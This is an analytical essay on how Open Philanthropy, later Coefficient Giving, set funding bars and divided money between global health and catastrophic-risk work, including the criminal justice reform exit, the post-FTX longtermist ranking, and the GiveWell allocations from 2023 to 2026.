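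The dispute over what happened next centres on criminal justice reform, a programme to reduce imprisonment in the United States. Staff valued a year of freedom from prison at $50,000, so a grant could cost up to $500 for each year of imprisonment it averted under the 100x bar, or $50 under a 1,000x bar. Open Philanthropy kept the programme until late 2021, when it spun the team out as an independent organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to cover its first three and a half years. Its stated reason was that GiveWell's charities could use large sums more cost-effectively than programmes for citizens of wealthy countries.

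Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, asked why the organisation had taken so long to act on this. Sempere, who works at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, counted about $200 million in grants from 2013 to 2021, half of them after the 2019 post. He quoted a 2020 interview in which Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said that staff could show a return of around 250x, against about 1,000x for GiveWell. (She thought the true figure was closer to 1,000x, because much of the benefit was missing from the estimate.)

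Sempere also built his own model, which assumed that $2–20 billion would buy a 1–10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25–75%, and that the reform would come 5 to 50 years sooner than otherwise. He first reported an average cost of $76,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a unit much like a DALY averted. Commenters objected that averaging the ratio of cost to benefit gives huge weight to cases where the benefit is tiny. Sempere added a correction that divides the average cost by the average benefit, which gives $8,160. The same method gives $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation's nets, about 33 times better. Closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, an unusually good project, came out at $837, not much worse than GiveDirectly at $690.

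These results depend heavily on the odds of success. In the comments on the review, a reader who had worked on criminal justice reform and received money from Open Philanthropy guessed that the organisation had originally expected $500 million to $5 billion to buy a 5–50% chance of success. With a quarter of the cost and five times the chance, reform becomes 20 times as cost-effective, at about $400 per QALY, which closes most of the gap with bed nets. The reader pointed out that the US incarceration rate had fallen by 20% between 2008 and 2019. Sempere answered that only the part of such a fall that would not have happened anyway should count.

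The case against keeping the programme doesn't depend on the model, which is too sensitive to settle how good the programme was. Cockburn's figure of 250x and Open Philanthropy's own explanation in 2021 both put it below the new bar. The remaining question is how quickly Open Philanthropy acted on that bar. Sempere had noticed a surge in grants just after the 2019 post and wondered whether they were parting gifts. Open Philanthropy replied that it records multi-year grants in full when it makes them, and that the programme's budget had been steady at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere still wondered why so many of the 2019 grants ran for several years. If the budget was steady, the tenfold rise in the bar had no visible effect on it for more than two years.

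Open Philanthropy defended the slow exit as a policy. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared a sudden change of priorities, and good programme officers could work elsewhere. It wanted both groups to trust that it would not leave abruptly, and it accepted some spending below the bar to keep that trust. Sempere suspected that worldview diversification had also contributed, by becoming a "peace pact" between causes that discouraged people from comparing them. The commitments are a likelier explanation, since criminal justice and bed nets were in the same portfolio and, as he acknowledged, official policy was to compare causes within it.

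### How far the bar governed grants

According to Oehlsen's 2024 article, GHW makes a grant "if and only if" it expects the grant to beat the bar. Open Philanthropy described a less strict approach in 2023. About 75% of the GHW spending it projected for 2024, excluding GiveWell's recommendations, rested on budgets it had promised to programme officers in earlier years. Officers had considerable freedom within those budgets, and the leadership expected to approve some grants that it personally judged to be below the bar. The bar mattered most when the organisation was deciding whether to start a new programme, and would affect existing programmes gradually as it set their annual budgets.

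GiveWell came closer to the textbook method of ranking grants in one list and funding those above a cut-off, but Open Philanthropy set the total budget first. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $300 million for that year and tentatively $500 million for each of the next two, instead of promising to fund everything above a bar of 1,000x. He reasoned that if GiveWell found far more good grants than expected, other teams probably would too, and Open Philanthropy should then raise the bar. The bar therefore depended partly on the budget, and was a better guide to where new money should go than to the quality of any particular grant.

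### Ranking the longtermist grants

Longtermist grants had no equivalent of the DALY. In theory, one could estimate how much each grant reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe per dollar, and fund those that reduce it by more than the last dollar would. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, wrote that he had tried this and seen others try, but had never found the results convincing enough to depart from his informal judgement. He thought useful estimates would take far more time than anyone had yet spent on them.

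Karnofsky needed some kind of funding bar quickly because Open Philanthropy had paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed another large funder. The leaders of the longtermist teams ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million for a project might rank well above the second. Karnofsky merged the lists, added some grants by funders associated with FTX, and divided the result into tiers.

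He then worked out how much the portfolio could afford. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50. He assumed that longtermist work would receive 30–50% of all Open Philanthropy's money. With a "heavy dose of intuition", he and his colleagues settled on a level at which spending could still roughly double before reaching the 20-year rate. They would fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 in some cases, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

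About 40% of the grant money from the past 18 months went to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would still qualify. A reader found 142 longtermist grants since July 2021 in the public database, worth about $235 million, and the ten largest made up more than half of that total. A small applicant therefore can't infer much about their chances from the 55% figure.

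Another reader asked how many times better a grant now had to be. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said the difficulty of giving one was much of the reason for using a ranking. A ranking can show that one grant is better than another, but not that either is good enough to fund, because even a field full of poor grants would have a tier 1. Open Philanthropy therefore needed another basis for deciding to spend at this rate instead of saving more or giving the money to GHW.

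Some readers asked why Open Philanthropy planned to spend over 20 to 50 years if transformative AI might arrive within a decade or so. The reply on Open Philanthropy's behalf was that money may be more useful close to AI's arrival, when the best strategy is clearer, and that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait is some reason to spend more slowly. Faster spending would make sense if the grants just below the bar were strong enough, but the staff who had looked over the ranking did not think they were.

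Several readers wanted to see the tiers. One, from the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, argued that founders were more hesitant to start longtermist projects than global health projects because they could not tell what would qualify. Supporters also argued that publication would help other donors fill gaps and let outsiders challenge the judgements, as GiveWell did. Opponents replied that readers would take a tier as a judgement of the whole organisation rather than of one grant, and that the public would lack most of the information behind it. They added that grantees would dispute their tiers, which would take up senior staff's time. The ranking was also hasty, and one commenter suggested treating each tier as accurate to within one tier either way. People from a few organisations, including Rethink Priorities, volunteered to have their tiers published. Karnofsky said he could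 give little public detail because the bar consisted of comparisons with specific grants that his staff knew.

### An exchange rate nobody states

At 2,000x, $1 million from GHW should avert at least 20,000 DALYs. In the same year, Open Philanthropy was willing to spend $1 million on a grant at the bottom of tier 4. If it could have moved that money to GHW but didn't, it acted as though the grant was worth about 20,000 DALYs. It never published a rate for converting the value of such grants into DALYs, and readers can't use a ranking to check whether the implied rate is reasonable.

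Sempere (2023) argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that the hidden exchange rate between causes can also be inconsistent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a funder gives each of two causes a fixed sum every year. In the first year, the last $1 million for health averts 20,000 DALYs and the last $1 million for catastrophic risk buys two units of safety. In the second year, health opportunities are worse and safety opportunities are better, so the same amounts avert 10,000 DALYs and buy four units. The funder has treated a unit of safety as worth 10,000 DALYs in the first year and 2,500 in the second. If it had moved $1 million from safety to health in the first year and from health to safety in the second, it would have averted 10,000 more DALYs and bought two more units of safety.

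Sempere's preferred remedy is to estimate the relative value of different causes and equalise returns across them. A fair objection is that the worldviews may be incommensurable, in which case there is no correct exchange rate to apply consistently. This does not undermine the example, because each worldview in it gains by its own standards. Even a longtermist who cares nothing for DALYs would accept the swap for the extra two units. Sempere allowed that worldviews could trade with each other, but disliked the idea because the terms would depend on who bargained best.

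The better reply is that under the 2018 rules, which Sempere quotes, each bucket could save instead of spending a fixed sum every year. In the example, the health bucket would spend $1 million more in the first year and $1 million less in the second, and the safety bucket would do the reverse. They would get the whole gain without trading or agreeing on a rate. Under the last-dollar rule, this is what they should do. They don't need cardinal estimates either. Each bucket only needs to know whether its marginal grant this year is better than its marginal grant next year, which a ranking like Karnofsky's can show.

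Sempere said he had little insight into how Open Philanthropy worked and expected its real system to be more sophisticated than the one he criticised. His argument applies to Open Philanthropy to the extent that its budgets were rigid in practice. The commitments behind 75% of GHW's internal spending suggest that many were. Saving within each bucket also does not change the size of the buckets. Deciding whether to move $1 million permanently from one to the other would require comparing 20,000 DALYs with a tier-4 grant. Sempere guessed that Open Philanthropy could develop much better estimates for less than $10 million, although he described the existing methods for longtermist work as very rudimentary.

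## Why was the balance reopened in 2022 and 2023, and what changed?

At the start of 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its grants that year and triple them by 2025. Then the stock market fell. The assets available for grants lost about half their value over the year, largely because Moskovitz still held a large stake in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and its share price dropped. GiveWell's charities got $350 million instead of the $500 million tentatively planned. That autumn, the loss also helped persuade Berger and his colleagues to review the split between the portfolios.

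FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks through his Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had never taken FTX money, but it now had many more projects to consider and less money of its own. It paused most new longtermist commitments, though it still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet any new funding standard.

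The pause ended around the turn of the year, once staff had a higher bar for grants, based on Karnofsky's hasty ranking of past ones. He announced this on 30 January 2023 in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Despite the higher bar, he expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. He also said that the review of the split, which he was not leading, might give longtermist work more than half of all the money.

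### The case for moving money

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began a review to advise Moskovitz and Tuna on how to divide their money between GHW and the longtermist portfolio, which was soon renamed Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR). Berger published the reasoning in March 2024.

He argued that a loss of assets should reduce GHW's funding more than GCR's. Many GHW grants were only slightly above the funding bar, so raising it a little excluded many of them. Possible GCR grants varied more, with some far above the bar and others far below it, so a small rise made less difference.

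Open Philanthropy had explained in October 2023 that the clustering was mostly a feature of GiveWell's recommendations. Returns to GiveWell's programmes fall slowly as spending grows, whereas research and advocacy depend on a small supply of people. GiveWell also had other donors who would fund its best programmes anyway, so Open Philanthropy's money affected only whether programmes near the bar were funded.

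A moderate rise in the bar can justify a large cut in Open Philanthropy's contribution to GiveWell, because other donors keep giving. For a rough calculation, suppose GiveWell has $600 million, including $350 million from Open Philanthropy, and doubling its money would halve the value of its last dollar. If the bar rises by three quarters, roughly as GHW's did between July 2022 and 2023, GiveWell's total should fall to about $343 million. The other donors still give $250 million, so Open Philanthropy should give only $93 million, almost three quarters less than before. The actual figure was $100 million, although Open Philanthropy did not say that it used this method.

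The claim about GCR grants is harder to check, because that portfolio had no unit for measuring how far a grant was above the bar. Karnofsky's ranking gives some reason to doubt the claim, since he estimated that the new bar would have excluded about 45% of recent longtermist spending. The longtermist bar may have risen much further than GHW's, but nobody can tell without a common unit.

Berger also assumes that the two bars should rise together. If each worldview had a fixed share of the capital, losing half the assets would halve the money available to each, however the grants were distributed. Berger treats the portfolios more like parts of a single budget.

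The collapse of FTX provided a separate argument. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without that money, its estimate of future funding for the field fell by more than half. Berger assumed logarithmic returns, Open Philanthropy's default where it lacks clear data. If total funding of *S* does *k* × ln(*S*) of good, the next dollar does *k*/*S*, so halving *S* doubles that dollar's value. For example, if a field had expected $30 billion and now expects $12 billion, an extra dollar is worth 2.5 times as much.

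The formula is a convention, and the real curve could be steeper or flatter. The doubling is also measured against a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Most of the forecast billions were never going to arrive, so GCR work needed more money than Open Philanthropy realised even before November 2022.

Berger's remaining argument for GCR concerned AI, which had become a major public issue after the release of ChatGPT. AI risk now received much more attention, but still little money from other philanthropists. It also looked more tractable, since governments were holding summits, drafting laws and setting up AI safety institutes. The rapid progress in AI had also changed the view of the problem's importance held by Berger, who now ran both portfolios, but not that of some of his colleagues, who had already expected it. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter two years later, Berger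 wrote that he had initially been sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought.

Tractability improved unevenly. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called that year's policy progress disappointing. California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill, high-profile US Senate discussions had led to no meaningful legislation, and an organised lobby had formed against safety regulation. Technical research had gone better, because more capable models allowed researchers to test some long-predicted dangers.

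### Doubling one portfolio

The review concluded that extra money should go to GCR if Open Philanthropy could find good enough grants. It aimed to roughly double GCR spending over the next few years while keeping the higher bar it had set after FTX collapsed. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some earlier spending in the field. One example was a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford. Open Philanthropy approved the grant when FTX's commitments made money seem plentiful, and later asked the owner to sell. Berger did not think it was a big problem in itself that the grant fell below the new bar. If a funder's expected funding halves and all its past grants still look good, he reasoned, it was probably spending too cautiously before. But he regretted not objecting at the time, because the "effective altruist castle" harmed the reputations of people who had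 nothing to do with it.

The plan depended on a growing supply of good grants. Berger estimated that the set of GCR opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate it would double in about 21 months, and even at 26% a year it would double in three years. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the GCR bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

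In May 2023, Berger promised a "house view" on the allocation by the end of the year. The account he published in March 2024 gave a direction and a spending target for GCR, but not the percentage of money each portfolio would get. He said the plans remained within the range Open Philanthropy had already described publicly.

GCR grantmaking hardly grew in 2023. It had increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled, and Berger thought he had hired too slowly. The expansion in 2023 was "more about staffing than funding", and he expected a large hiring round to bring in ten to fifteen people.

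A reader commenting on Berger's review called the doubling target potentially "wildly conservative". The reader guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year and could eventually spend over $20 billion, so even a doubled budget would use less than 2% of that money a year. Many people who had studied the question expected transformative AI within ten years. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that staff shortages were the main constraint. The reader answered that each hour of staff time could, at least in theory, move more money.

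The review also delayed some of GHW's work. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to start looking for someone to run a programme on lead poisoning and other public health regulation, but it waited because it did not know what the budget would be. Lead got its own budget line six months later. Berger considered this and several other delays, taken together, a mistake.

### What GiveWell lost

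In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations. This averaged $100 million a year, the same as in 2020 and down from $350 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy expected GHW's total spending to stay near its 2021 level for the next couple of years, which was less than staff had anticipated. It planned to maintain or increase funding for GHW's own programmes, so the reduction fell on funding for GiveWell's recommendations.

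Open Philanthropy attributed the higher GHW bar to the growth of GCR opportunities, its smaller assets, and better GHW grants. Its assets had partly recovered by then but were still about a third below their level at the end of 2021. It expected the GHW bar to be up to 30% higher than GiveWell's, with a wide margin of error, and warned that this could be its last large commitment to GiveWell if the gap proved real. It spread the money over three years partly because it felt an obligation to GiveWell and its charities and wanted to give them time to adjust.

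GiveWell raised $355 million in its 2023 reporting year, compared with $603 million the year before. Other donors gave about $255 million, almost the same as in 2022, so the fall was due to Open Philanthropy's cut. The amount GiveWell directed to charities and its own operations fell more sharply, by 51% to $216 million, partly because GiveWell had expected less support from Open Philanthropy and chose to save money for later years, including about $146 million from Open Philanthropy's earlier commitments.

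GiveWell had expanded its research in 2021, hoping to raise $1 billion a year by 2025, but it now dropped that projection. It kept its goal of raising $500 million from other donors by 2025 and stepped up its fundraising. It still funded only programmes at least ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and expected some programmes that could save a life for roughly $7,500 to go unfunded.

Giving by other donors grew more slowly than GiveWell had hoped. Open Philanthropy had justified the cut partly by citing GiveWell's projection that these donors would give $421 million in 2024. They gave $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The shortfall weakened that reason for the cut, because GiveWell is more likely to have strong programmes left unfunded when other donors give less.

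### The money from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. It still planned to increase its overall giving, but working in so many fields had stretched it "too thin", and its leaders lacked the time to engage with each one. Good Ventures made this decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

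AI grants were also slow to grow. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger later thought this was too little. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of past grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that AI progress was making this research more useful.

The rise came later and was much steeper. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives totals for a broader category that also includes AI security and building up the field. The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million by September 2026. In March 2026,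 Berger had written that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the urgency. Many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner, possibly within a few years. It was also preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, which grantees would be better able to use if they expanded now. Staff time remained the main constraint, but each grantmaker was moving more money. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and some grants were far larger. The largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. This is close to what the reader had suggested in 2024.

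GiveWell's funding recovered too. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026. Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023, which by Berger's earlier figures would put them at least near their end-of-2021 level. Yet the GHW bar had fallen only slightly, from about 2,100x to about 2,000x, so the loss of assets cannot explain why it was still so high. Coefficient Giving said this was partly because its newer programmes, such as those on economic growth and lead exposure, kept finding better grants.

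Coefficient Giving had also changed its mind about the gap between its bar and GiveWell's. When the two organisations compared estimates for a new sample of grants, Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did, up from 1.27 times in the 2022 comparison. GiveWell is more sceptical of policy and research grants, whose success is harder to predict. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both organisations' judgements and raised its overall conversion factor from 1.18 to 1.6. It also raised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes from health, which it values more highly than GiveWell does. Together these changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, enough to eliminate the expected gap of up to 30%. If Open Philanthropy had used the new conversion in 2023, it would probably have had reason to cut its funding for GiveWell's recommendations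 less.

Seven months later the sum changed again. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a "one-off surge" agreed with Good Ventures, mainly because both expected much more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and other donors, and wanted to fund good programmes now, before the best opportunities were taken. They also thought that transformative AI, if it went well, could make the world rich enough to need less global health aid later. Good Ventures had already wanted to spend faster for a long time.

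Coefficient Giving halved the GHW bar to about 1,000x, and GiveWell's allocation grew almost sixfold. The same sensitivity to the bar had hurt GiveWell in 2023. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its 2026 grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025.

The surge depends on another forecast of how much money other donors will provide. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the expected funding into three uncertain quantities: the value of some extremely volatile assets, the share that will soon go to philanthropy, and the share of that which will go to global health and wellbeing. The organisation thought the total was as likely to be much larger than it expected as to be low or zero. It had made a similar forecast about FTX and been badly wrong. This time it acknowledged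 the risk publicly, and many of the grants pay for health programmes that do good whether or not the later money arrives, though grantees that expand in expectation of future donors are at greater risk if it doesn't.

In March 2024, Berger said he expected to revisit the allocation between GHW and GCR before the end of 2026. As of 19 November 2026, the recent posts on Coefficient Giving's blog included no such review. In his March 2026 letter, Berger acknowledged that the organisation still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews". But nearly every fund had a larger budget that year, and he wanted staff to focus less on marginal tradeoffs.
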